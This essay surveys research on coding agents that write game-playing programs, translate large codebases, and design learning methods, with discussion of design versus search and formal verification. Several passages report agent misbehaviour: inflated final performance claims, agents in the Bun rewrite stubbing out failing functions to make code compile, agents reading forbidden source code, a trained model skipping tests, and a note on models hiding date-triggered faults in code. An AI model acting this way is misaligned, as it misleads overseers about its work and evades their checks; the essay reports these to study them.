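In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a simulator for a game from its written rules and a few recordings of random play. Each recorded move became a test, and Gemini revised the simulator until it passed them all or ran out of attempts. A standard tree search, like AlphaZero's, then used the simulator to look ahead and choose moves. Gemini also wrote functions to judge positions, and the researchers picked the best through a tournament. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games. The researchers had invented four of the ten so that Gemini could not have seen them before.

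A language model wrote code for both the simulator, which encodes the game's rules, and the evaluation of positions. AlphaZero's developers supplied the rules themselves and left the evaluation to training. Someone who knows the game can check the simulator line by line, and if it is correct, the program plays better when it has more time to look ahead.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the simulator is correct. Kevin Murphy, who worked on both projects, gives an example in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (2026). If a game uses a four-sided die, a simulator with a six-sided die can still reproduce every recorded roll. An agent using that simulator will plan for fives and sixes that never come up. Hidden information makes such errors more likely. Murphy reports that gin rummy was too hard for the method, and that learning a card game without ever seeing the opponents'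 cards took hundreds of attempts.

Code world models have also done poorly outside board and card games. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on Pong, two systems that wrote a simulator and planned with it scored −19 and −17, while the program that chose actions directly scored +18. Predicting the exact path of every object is harder than moving a paddle to the right place, and a simulator's errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

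### What the programs could see

The agents in these studies received very different kinds of information, most of it in a form that a program could use directly.

| Task | Information given to the agent | Baseline | Result for the programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 Atari games (Weng) | Screen images, and trials | PPO, 10 million steps | Median 0.81, against 0.88 and 0.92 |
| 6 Atari games (Ahmed and colleagues) | Objects with positions and speeds, and trials | PPO, 20 million steps | Better on 3, worse on 3 |
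| 13 flow-control tasks (Garnier and colleagues) | Sensor readings, and trials | Best trained network | Better on 8, equal on 2, worse on 3 |
| 16 games and control tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Source code, and trials | Model-free networks | Better on 15, worse on 1 |
| The same 16 tasks | Task descriptions, and trials | Model-free networks | Better on 15, worse on 1 |
| Locomotion and robot hand (Zhang and colleagues) | Source code and recordings, no trials | Best network method | Worse on average in both |
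| 16 one-player text games (Lou and colleagues) | Text, and trials | GPT-5.2-High choosing each move | 0.870, against 0.844 |
| 10 board and card games (Lehrach and colleagues) | Written rules and recorded games | Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing each move | Equal or better on 9 |

Only Weng's programs had to work from images, and those images were simple. In Breakout, for example, the ball is always the same few pixels in the same colour. Weng also tried VizDoom, a test based on the three-dimensional shooting game *Doom*. Codex wrote code that picked out enemies and supplies by colour and grouped neighbouring pixels into objects. In a basic task, collecting a medical kit, the program averaged 0.94 over ten games, close to the 1.01 of a version that was given the objects' positions, though its worst game scored only 0.29.

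Weng could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet, with its far more varied photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. Weng proposes that small networks handle perception while programs handle rules, safety limits and recent experience. MonoRace's racing drone already combines a network with designed geometry in a similar way.

ImageNet would still be a useful test of automated designers. The best entry with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2% in 2012, and a coding agent could try thousands of new features in the time a researcher needs to try a few. If the agent's error rate fell well below 26.2% and kept falling as it used more computing power, the shortage of human designers would look like the main reason that hand-built vision lost.

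## How coding agents work, and whether people can understand what they write

A coding agent can raise its Breakout score by working out why the ball has stopped hitting bricks, or by changing numbers until the score goes up. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the agent designed the program or searched for it.

A coding agent can either design a system or search for one. The language model runs inside a layer of software, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness, that lets it read files, write code and run commands. The harness returns the output, such as an error message or a game score, and the model uses it to choose the next step. The paper points out that code suits this loop because a computer can run it, a reader can inspect it, and it preserves earlier work. The loop runs equally well whether or not the model learns why a change helped.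 By Christiano's test, the agent is designing if its explanation determines what it builds, and searching if only the score does.

### Keeping whatever scores best

Google DeepMind has built two systems that use a score to choose which programs to build on. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described one of them, FunSearch, in *Nature* in December 2023. People write a program with one function missing and a second program that scores the result. FunSearch prompts a language model with a few of the better versions of the function so far, and the model writes another. The system runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. High-scoring versions are more likely to appear in later prompts, and the cycle repeats up to millions of times.

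FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with three positions along each axis, chosen so that no three are in a line (a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the other). The goal is to include as many points as possible. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, does the same with whole files of code and can get results with only thousands of attempts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires.

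The language model may well reason about its changes, but the system selects programs by their scores, whether or not the model's explanations are true. This is search in Flint's sense, with a much better source of candidates than random edits.

Even so, people can often read the winning programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one for a related problem, noticed that it treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically, and used that symmetry to find larger sets. AlphaEvolve found a short rule that Google uses to assign jobs to its computers, and the rule recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. DeepMind preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug the rule. In both cases, people explained the program after the search had found it.

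### An empty file and an unseen exam

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studied what coding agents do when nobody tells them how to work. Each session starts with a description of a game, a raw interface for observing and acting, and an empty file. The agent gets no example program, no budget and no deadline, and it works unattended, normally until it decides to stop. The program in the file then plays a set of unseen games without calling the language model. Huang and Xiao saved the intermediate versions and later tested about 5,000 of them to compare what an agent had reported with what its programs could do.

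The simplest of the main games was a roguelike, a dungeon game like NetHack. It was written privately and never published, so no model could have memorised its code or anyone's solutions, as Codex might have done with the public tasks that Zhang and colleagues used. The program was tested on 80 new dungeons. In StarCraft II, a war game, it had to gather resources, build an army and destroy an opponent in 16 new games. The third game was a free version of Civilization, in which a single trial could take hours.

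When agents had to write the roguelike program in one go, even the best group averaged at most 27%. Giving them a full specification changed little. Letting them play the game while they worked added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. So most of the strong agents' success came from what they learned by experiment.

Newer models did much better, based on average success rates for three of them. At StarCraft II's hardest setting, the built-in opponent has advantages that ordinary players don't get.

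| Model | Roguelike | StarCraft II, "Elite" | StarCraft II, hardest setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 0% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% | 69% |

Luck had a large effect on the last figure. GPT-6 Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games, although the model and the instructions were the same each time. In Civilization, its three programs won all 48 games against one opponent at normal difficulty, whereas Fable 5's programs had won an average of 4.7%.

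GPT-6 Astra's roguelike programs cleared 75 of the 80 dungeons by the fifth to eighth version. No method that made blind changes and kept the best could match that result in so few versions. The agent must have chosen its changes well, using its general knowledge of such games and what it saw when its programs failed.

### What the agents found out

Huang and Xiao also read the agents' messages and commands for evidence of research. They counted an investigation only if the agent noticed something, stated an explanation, ran a test that could tell this explanation from another, and made a decision. A keyword-guided pass over 39 sessions found 204 investigations. When the researchers reread two Civilization sessions in full, they found that this pass had missed most of the investigations there, catching only 9 of 31 in one and 7 of 127 in the other. In those two sessions, the agents gave a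 reason and ran a check for most changes. In each, 26% of the investigations ended with the agent revising or rejecting its own explanation.

In one StarCraft II session, a program won a game but used 46,824 of the 48,000 time steps allowed. The agent added code to record what the army was doing, rather than adjusting a few numbers and trying again. It found that the army was "attacking" without any record of where the enemy's buildings were, so it wandered about. The agent then wrote a routine that sends squads to search the whole map. The program won the same game in 67% fewer steps, and the finished version won 14 of 16 games in the exam.

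This is close to Flint's account of design, and Flint's own mistake with Google's error codes was discovered in the same way. But not all agents worked this way. On the roguelike, the strongest models built measuring tools, while weaker ones mostly tuned constants and ran the game again. Whether an agent's work resembles design or search can therefore depend on the model, even when the harness is the same.

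A correct explanation of one part does not make the whole program good. In a Civilization session, five new groups of settlers disappeared one after another. The agent blamed enemy attacks and built escorts, which didn't help. It then found in the game's log that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food. The agent changed the rule for building them, replayed the same game and confirmed that a new group survived. Its finished program still won only 2 of 16 games. Another agent worked on Civilization for about 190 hours, played some 300 versions, and ended with a program that won no games.

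The agents' summaries of their own work were less reliable than their investigations. Of their 21 final claims about the finished program, 18 were higher than its exam score, whereas the measurements they made along the way were not consistently too high or too low. One likely reason is that the agents often repeated old tests in the last round. In 65 of 91 roguelike sessions, that round included only dungeons the agent had already used.

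Huang and Xiao tested a remedy by pausing sessions and continuing each one in two copies, one with its old set of test dungeons and one with a new set, without telling either copy which it had. With Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs finished, and the copy with new dungeons did better in all nine, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The new dungeons had no clear effect with Claude Opus 5, most of whose programs were already near the maximum, or with Sonnet 5, some of whose copies never used the tests they were offered. The remedy is easy to apply, but so far it has worked for only one model in one game.

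### Two million programs on a laptop

The strongest evidence that agents do more than sample would come from comparing them directly with a program that tries everything. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, using 14 small games in which a character might chase a target, mow a lawn or play football. Every policy had to be written in the same small language, which can measure distances and directions but can't store memories or plan routes.

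Their exhaustive search builds the shortest expressions first and combines them into longer ones. The number of combinations grows extremely fast. In a toy language with one symbol *x* and one operation that joins two expressions, the number of expressions up to depth *d* is

*N*(*d*) = 1 + *N*(*d* − 1)²

Starting from one expression at depth 0, this gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 expressions at depths 1 through 5, and about 210 billion at depth 6. The researchers therefore wrote dozens of rules to discard redundant expressions, such as "not not A", and anything built from them.

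Each method had 20 minutes per game. Exhaustive search tested about two million programs on a laptop, while Codex, running GPT-5.5, tested about 540 and scored 24% lower. In one game, a mouse can press a button to make cheese appear. Exhaustive search found a program that makes the mouse circle the button, pressing it until cheese fills the map, and only then start collecting. Codex didn't find this strategy. When the researchers showed it the better program and asked why it had missed it, its usual answer was that it had framed the task too narrowly.

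A third method did best, scoring 23% above exhaustive search. Codex wrote the outline of a policy with one part left blank, and the search program tried every short expression that could fill the blank, testing about 170,000 programs. This method beat PPO networks trained on 100 million frames in ten of the 14 games, tied in one and lost in three. PPO still had the higher average because it won two of those three games by wide margins.

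The test favoured exhaustive search, because the researchers had designed a language in which useful programs are short. Exhaustive search would be impossible for programs as long as the StarCraft II ones that Huang and Xiao's agents wrote. Still, the result shows that an agent's reasoning does not always beat brute force. It also suggests dividing the work, so that the agent chooses the structure and a search fills in the details.

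Agents seem to benefit from what they learn during a session. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, and reports that they did better when they continued from earlier experience than when they started afresh several times. If agents were drawing programs at random, fresh starts would work just as well. But the result doesn't show whether agents are designing programs or finding them by evolutionary search, since FunSearch, which uses evolutionary search, also builds on its earlier programs.

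### Whether the agent leaves a true account

*Search versus design* asks for an artifact and its story to develop together, so that the need for a simple and accurate story limits what the designer builds. Huang and Xiao's agents partly meet this standard, since they explained most changes as they made them and tested the explanations. But those explanations are scattered across thousands of messages, and no agent was required to reject a program because it was hard to explain.

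Huang and Xiao checked whether investigations were real and how well the programs played. They also did not make the most important measurement, which is whether an engineer given an agent's account of a finished program can predict what the program would do in a new situation. That would test the account's accuracy in Flint's sense. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they tested their account of a bracket-closing circuit by predicting that it would fail on long lists. Huang and Xiao could check only one kind of statement against an exam, the agent's final claim about performance, and it was usually too favourable.

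An account can also be right in some conditions and wrong in others. GPT-6 Astra's best program for the hardest StarCraft II setting won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Its programs for the Elite level won nearly every exam game but at most one game in six against a stronger opponent, so someone who knew only their exam results would have overestimated them.

Gumin and colleagues' results complicate Flint's argument that search almost never produces clear programs. A search that tries the shortest programs first, in a language made for the purpose, finds programs of a few lines, whereas evolutionary methods often fill their programs with code that has no effect. One of the short programs steers through a maze by choosing the direction that has a long clear path and points roughly towards the goal, with a preference for the right. A program this short is easy to read and a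 good starting point for explaining how it behaves, but the researchers still had to watch it play to learn that it escapes from narrow dead ends and can get stuck in wide ones.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Programs that win games are small compared with commercial software. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how coding agents translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the agents, so his account is not independent. Willison provides some outside confirmation that the Rust version works. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's coding program, which runs on a very large number of computers.

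Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote the answers up as a guide, and the agents tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler, followed by every failure in a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers a year.

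At one point the agents behaved like an optimiser given the wrong score. Sumner had asked for code that compiled, so they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, and they began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both behaviours stopped within hours. His rule is a crude version of Flint's requirement, since it rejects code that has no simple explanation.

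Reading all of the Rust version's roughly 780,000 lines was impractical. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful review, one person would need 1,950 hours, or about a working year. At their peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but mainly checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and corrected the process when they weren't.

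Sumner says the team can still maintain Bun because the new Rust code follows the old Zig code almost line by line, so anyone who understood the old version understands the new one. That is plausible, but the understanding came from the people who wrote the original, so Bun is weak evidence that the team would understand a program of this size if agents had designed it from scratch.

Even the claim that each line does what it did before was slightly inaccurate. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the Zig version, for example, a check that a result was correct also performed the step that produced it. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the step disappeared too, and the program worked when developers tested it but failed for some users. The new version also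 fixes 128 faults that were in the old one.

### Whether people learn what the code does

Bun's team already knew its program well when the agents arrived, but many programmers now receive code for something they have never built. In a trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

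People who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better in the quiz than those who had it do the work. The trial was small and short. It tested people who were learning, and an experienced engineer reading code in a familiar language might do better. But the trial suggests that people don't absorb an explanation just because they have working code, and that a good explanation from an agent doesn't guarantee that anyone understands its program.

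Theoretical computer scientists have begun to require authors to understand the work they publish. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, had about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. Its organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027, and perhaps many more if they did nothing to limit growth. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the new rules on the grounds that authors can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results.

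Each paper therefore needs a video in which an author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the proof overcomes them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the video to be 20 to 30 minutes long. The author must be visible and give the talk themselves, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, no matter how good the mathematics is. STOC's *Call for Papers* also limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to disclose any substantial use of AI.

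In Flint's terms, STOC now asks for an artifact together with a story that at least one person can tell. The rule has a weakness, because someone can rehearse a half-hour explanation that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't question the speaker in a recording. Reviewers also don't have to watch it. The organisers call the rules an experiment, and they won't announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

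### Proof as another way to trust a program

People can sometimes trust a program that nobody has read. Bun moved to Rust partly because the Rust compiler rejects certain mistakes automatically. A common fault in the old version was using memory after giving it back, which can crash the program. The compiler catches this fault in ordinary Rust code, but people must check for it themselves in code that programmers have marked "unsafe", which makes up about 4% of the new version.

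Formal verification extends this to whatever property someone can write down exactly. The statement of the property is the specification. For a sorting program with input *a* and output *b*, it has two parts:

*b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every position *i*

count(*v*, *b*) = count(*v*, *a*) for every value *v*

The specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires that the output be in order and that it contain the same numbers as the input. The second condition is needed because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. Whoever writes the program, human or AI, also supplies a proof that it meets the specification for every possible list. A small program then checks each step of the proof. The user has to understand the specification and trust the checker, but can ignore the code and the proof.

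A good specification is therefore a simple description of what a program does, and the checker guarantees that the description is accurate. The guarantee covers only what the specification includes. The specification above sets no limit on running time, so a program that sorts correctly would pass however slow it was.

The largest published test of AI models on such tasks is *A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, in which Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and asked several models for a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver fills in many of the steps, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to write out more of the proof. The sets of problems also differed, so the gap isn't only due to the languages. On a related task, adding proofs to existing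 Dafny programs, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have since proved major open conjectures, so the 2025 rates are probably well below what today's models can do. But most of the tasks were single functions, far smaller than Bun.

Writing the specification can be harder to automate safely than writing the proof. In Verina, a May 2025 benchmark of 189 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct and complete specifications only about half the time. A checker will reject an invalid proof, but someone has to read the specification to notice that it leaves out something the user wanted.

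Nobody knows how to write a useful specification for recognising a cat. A small colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The specification would have to say which of these lists show a cat, and a formula that did so would already be a cat recogniser. Verification depends on a correct answer being much easier to describe than to produce, as it is with sorting. Similarly, Fu and colleagues exclude raw perception and human intentions from what they count as code. A program can process an image or record a request, but no line of code can determine what the image shows or what the person meant.

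People can specify weaker properties of an image classifier *f*. One is that changing every pixel of a photograph *x* by no more than a small amount ε leaves the label the same:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

This property is useful, but a program that calls everything a cat satisfies it perfectly. To check whether a program recognises cats correctly, people still have to use labelled photographs, as search does. Proofs about larger systems have the same problem wherever the specification needs an ordinary word such as "harm", and so does the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

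### A designer that search produced

Every agent here depends on a language model whose parameters came from gradient descent. Critics can fairly say that this moves the problem of understanding from the code to the model without solving it. Nobody can read the model's parameters, so nobody knows why it chose one structure over another, or whether a blind spot affects everything it writes. Agents also do things nobody asked for. In 30 of 292 roguelike sessions, they read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging it, though this gave them no measurable advantage in the exam.

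The reply is that people can examine a program without understanding whoever wrote it. A human engineer's brain came from evolution and nobody can read its neurons, but regulators still approve the engineer's aircraft by examining the aircraft. A decision program runs without the language model that wrote it, so people can read it, test it on new cases, or change one line and see what happens. A proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. People can also test a network that makes the decisions itself, but they can't read it line by line or change a single rule in it.

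The strength of the reply depends on whether the check is independent. Claude both wrote and reviewed Bun's new code, so a mistake that the model tends to miss could have passed both stages. Bun's main protection was the Rust compiler and a test suite that existed before the rewrite, neither of which came from that process. When an agent writes the program, the tests and the specification, the user has much less to rely on.

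Checking code also gets harder if its designer might be trying to hide something. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write malicious code that looked innocent, and the winning entries were hard to catch even for readers who knew there was a trick. A capable model could presumably do the same, and ordinary tests would miss a fault that appears only on a chosen date. A proof would rule out such a fault if the specification covered that behaviour. For behaviour the specification didn't cover, people would have to understand the code well enough to see that a line had no legitimate purpose. They could do that for a maze policy of a few lines, but not for 780,000 lines that agents wrote in less than two weeks.

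## AI systems that design learning methods

A coding agent that can write a program to replace a trained network can also look for a better way to train one. Christiano hoped that automated designers might let design catch up with search, but if agents are equally good at both jobs, they would help search just as much. Researchers began automating parts of machine learning years before coding agents existed, so there is a fair amount of evidence about what machines discover and whether people use it.

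### Arranging the units

People traditionally chose how to arrange a network's units and left only the weights to an optimiser. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to design another. The first network proposed an image classifier by listing the number and size of the filters in each layer. Zoph and Le then trained that classifier and used its accuracy as the reward for training the first network by reinforcement learning. After 12,800 proposals, tested on 800 graphics processors at a time, the best classifier had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which was about as good as the best networks people had designed.

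Few early papers checked how much of this success came from the clever search method. Suppose 5% of the arrangements on offer are good enough. The chance that *n* random picks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

or about 95% for 60 picks. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar gave random search the same shortcut that its rivals used, which was to share trained weights among candidates. It had an error rate of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against 2.76% for a leading method, and matched the best automated results on a language test. People had apparently done much of the work beforehand, by choosing a set of options in which most combinations worked well.

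Some of the discoveries lasted. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google searched for small changes to the transformer that would make it learn faster. One that worked was to have one step square its output after replacing negative numbers with zero. Nvidia later used this change in its Nemotron language models. The change takes one line of readable code, but the search did not show why it helps.

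More recent systems use language models to propose changes. In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues in Shanghai described ASI-Arch, a system that ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 hours of processor time. They reported 106 new versions of linear attention, a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. By their own analysis, about half of the ideas in the best versions came from human papers, most of the rest came from studying earlier experiments, and only about 7% seemed original. The tests used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so they don't show whether any of the 106 would improve a leading model.

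Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, from August 2025, used search for a narrower task. Engineers started with a trained language model and used a search to find which layers still needed full attention. They designed the replacement for the other layers themselves, and it needs less computation than full attention. Nvidia reported accuracy similar to that of comparable models and up to about 50 times the speed on very long texts.

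### Three rules for changing the weights

An optimiser can also tune the rule that changes a network's weights. Take the one-parameter model that learned to triple its input. It started at *w* = 1, where the slope of the error was −16, so a step of size η moves *w* to 1 + 16η and leaves an error of

(32η − 4)²

At η = 0.1 the remaining error is 0.64, and a slightly larger η would reduce it. An outer optimiser could therefore adjust η the way the inner one adjusts *w*. It would converge to 0.125, the value at which the inner optimiser reaches the right answer in a single step.

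VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues at Google presented in 2022, extends this idea from one number to a whole network. One part follows the progress of training and sets up tiny networks that calculate the change to each weight. Metz's team trained VeLO on thousands of small learning tasks, mostly by making random changes to it and noting which ones improved training. This took about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's specialised chips, equivalent to more than 300 years on a single chip.

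The team compared VeLO with Adam, the usual choice, which people designed in 2014. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the gradient's typical size. On half of 83 test tasks, VeLO trained networks more than four times as fast as Adam, even though the researchers tuned Adam's step size for each task and did not tune VeLO. But VeLO did badly on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, which were outside the range it was trained on.

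Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently in 2023 on an industry benchmark. They found that it did need tuning, reduced training error no faster than its competitors, and did not reliably reach better results. Training VeLO may not have required so much computation. In 2025 Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues reported that Celo, a smaller learned optimiser, did well on unfamiliar tasks after only 24 hours of training on a graphics processor. Neither optimiser has become a standard choice for training large models.

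Lion, from 2023, came from a search over short programs. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google started from AdamW, a common version of Adam, and used evolution to insert, delete and alter lines of code. Their best program contained needless steps, including an arcsine. People removed these after checking that the results stayed the same, and were left with

*c* = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

θ ← θ − η(sign(*c*) + λθ)

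*m* ← β₂*m* + (1 − β₂)*g*

Here *g* is the gradient for one weight, *m* is a running average of past gradients, and λ sets how fast the weights shrink. Lion combines the average with the new gradient to get *c* but uses only its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from the shrinking. If *m* is 0.2, *g* is −1 and β₁ is 0.9, then *c* is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight moves down by η, just as it would if *c* were 8. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves 32 gigabytes of memory on a model with eight billion weights at four bytes each.

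Google reported that Lion cut the computation for training some image models by up to a factor of five, and used it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Search had produced a readable rule, and Lizhang Chen and colleagues later showed that it in effect minimises the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

Muon came from people. Keller Jordan introduced it in 2024, drawing on work by Jeremy Bernstein and others about how to measure the size of a change to a weight matrix. Any matrix *M* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which means that it rotates its input, stretches it by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and rotates it again. In practice a few directions dominate the running average of the gradient, and a network then learns slowly in the others. Muon sets every stretch to 1:

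*W* ← *W* − η *UV*ᵀ

This does to directions what Lion does to single weights. Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be slow, so Muon uses repeated multiplication. A simple version replaces *X* with 1.5*X* − 0.5*XX*ᵀ*X*, which turns a stretch *s* into

1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Jordan used a faster formula of the same type and tuned its three constants by numerical optimisation, so designing even the rule with the clearest derivation involved a little search.

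In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon achieved the same result as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. It then used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, after adding a step to keep the scores in the model's attention layers from growing too large. Zhipu, another Chinese company, used Muon to train GLM-4.5.

Careful tuning of the older method, AdamW, shrinks the advantage. In September 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared about ten optimisers, each thoroughly tuned. Muon and others that work on whole matrices were the fastest, but their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Lion was about level with AdamW. Muon, the human-derived rule, has therefore done better so far than either of the machine-made ones, both in this test and in published use at scale. It also took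 the fewest resources to find, not counting the years of research that its designers had learned from.

### A learning rule that is itself a network

The best example of machines beating people at designing learning methods comes from reinforcement learning. An agent usually learns by predicting something useful, such as its future reward, and people decide what it should predict and how the predictions should change its behaviour. In *disco rl*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) left both decisions to a second network. Its output determines how the agent changes its policy and a set of extra predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance.

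The second network begins with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing from it. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own game. The researchers then calculate how changes to the second network would have affected the agents' later performance, and adjust the network in the direction that would have improved that performance, as with η in the one-parameter example.

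The version of the rule developed on the 57 standard Atari games reached a human-normalized score of 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the results. It beat every earlier rule, including MuZero's, and took much less computing time than MuZero. The search used about 600 million environment steps per game, the same number as three ordinary experiments. The rule also worked in games outside its training set. On NetHack, an agent trained with it would have placed third in the 2021 challenge, which hand-written programs won.

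DeepMind had been working towards this since at least 2020, when *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) described a rule learned in toy environments that worked on Atari but only achieved "non-trivial performance". The 2025 rule improved as the researchers added more games and experience, as Sutton would have predicted. That improvement sets a higher standard for decision programs to match. Weng compared Codex's Atari programs with PPO, a human-designed rule published in 2017.

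The discovered rule is a network, like the policy it trains, so it is harder to understand than the rules it beat. Nobody can read a policy trained with PPO either, but a programmer can read PPO's formula. The team of Oh and Kemaev had to study the extra predictions afterwards, and found that some anticipated large rewards. Automated discovery can also produce learning rules written as code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve wrote such rules for games with hidden information, and these also beat the existing ones.

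### Deciding how long to think

A language model often does better on a hard problem if it makes many attempts and takes the most common answer. The extra attempts cost money, so researchers have written rules for when to start another attempt and when to stop. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code write these rules instead. Their system is called AutoTTS, after "test-time scaling", the usual term for using more computation to produce an answer.

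The researchers first recorded 128 attempts at each problem and noted what the model would have answered after every 500 tokens. Any proposed program could then run on the recordings without using the language model again. Claude Code read the results and a step-by-step log of earlier programs, analyzed what had gone wrong, and wrote a new one. Five rounds took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the finished program tracks how agreement among the attempts changes over time. It starts new attempts when agreement barely changes, but not when agreement rises quickly. It gives more computation to attempts that match the current majority, and abandons an attempt only after it has disagreed with the majority for several rounds.

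Zheng and colleagues report about 70% fewer tokens than always making 64 attempts, with the same average accuracy. But ASC, a hand-written rule from 2023 that makes attempts one at a time and stops once a majority is clear, was a stronger baseline. The table gives accuracy and tokens per problem on two mathematics contests not used in the search.

| Language model | ASC (hand-written) | AutoTTS, low budget | AutoTTS, high budget |
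| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 23.2%, 617,000 | 21.8%, 254,000 | 24.6%, 481,000 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 34.3%, 594,000 | 38.6%, 344,000 | 40.6%, 646,000 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 60.2%, 333,000 | 59.8%, 349,000 | 60.5%, 649,000 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 62.8%, 486,000 | 61.1%, 379,000 | 62.7%, 711,000 |

Averaged over the four models, the low-budget setting used about 35% fewer tokens than ASC for the same accuracy, but nearly all of that reduction came from the two smallest models. ASC used fewer tokens and was more accurate than the low-budget setting on the 4-billion-parameter model, and than the high-budget setting on the 8-billion-parameter model. So the agent clearly improved on human rules for weak models and roughly matched them for stronger ones.

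When Claude Code saw only the scores and not the logs, its final program used 43% more tokens and was 1.5 points less accurate. Knowing why a program failed helped more than knowing only that it had failed, as it did for the agents that played StarCraft II.

Zheng and colleagues also had to limit what the agent could adjust. Without a limit, it wrote programs with up to ten separate settings and pushed them to extremes that suited the practice problems. The researchers therefore required a single setting that controlled all the others. Their own work had shifted from writing the rules to building the environment where an agent could test them.

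### Revising the tools during training

Researchers who train a language model to fix software usually leave its harness, the tools around it, unchanged. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed the model and harness together in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, using the HarnessAdapt-RL method on a small model with nine billion parameters.

The researchers trained the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Between rounds of training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read records of the attempts and proposed changes to the tools. The researchers kept a change if it raised either the success rate or the share of attempts that the model could learn from, and lowered neither. For example, after the model began to skip its tests late in training,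 GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the tool that prepares a finished repair so that the tool runs the related tests automatically.

A different language model wrote advice for individual tasks during training. The advice explained when and why a kind of repair works, without naming the code to change. Advice that nearly gave the answer raised scores during training, but the model being trained did worse once the advice was removed.

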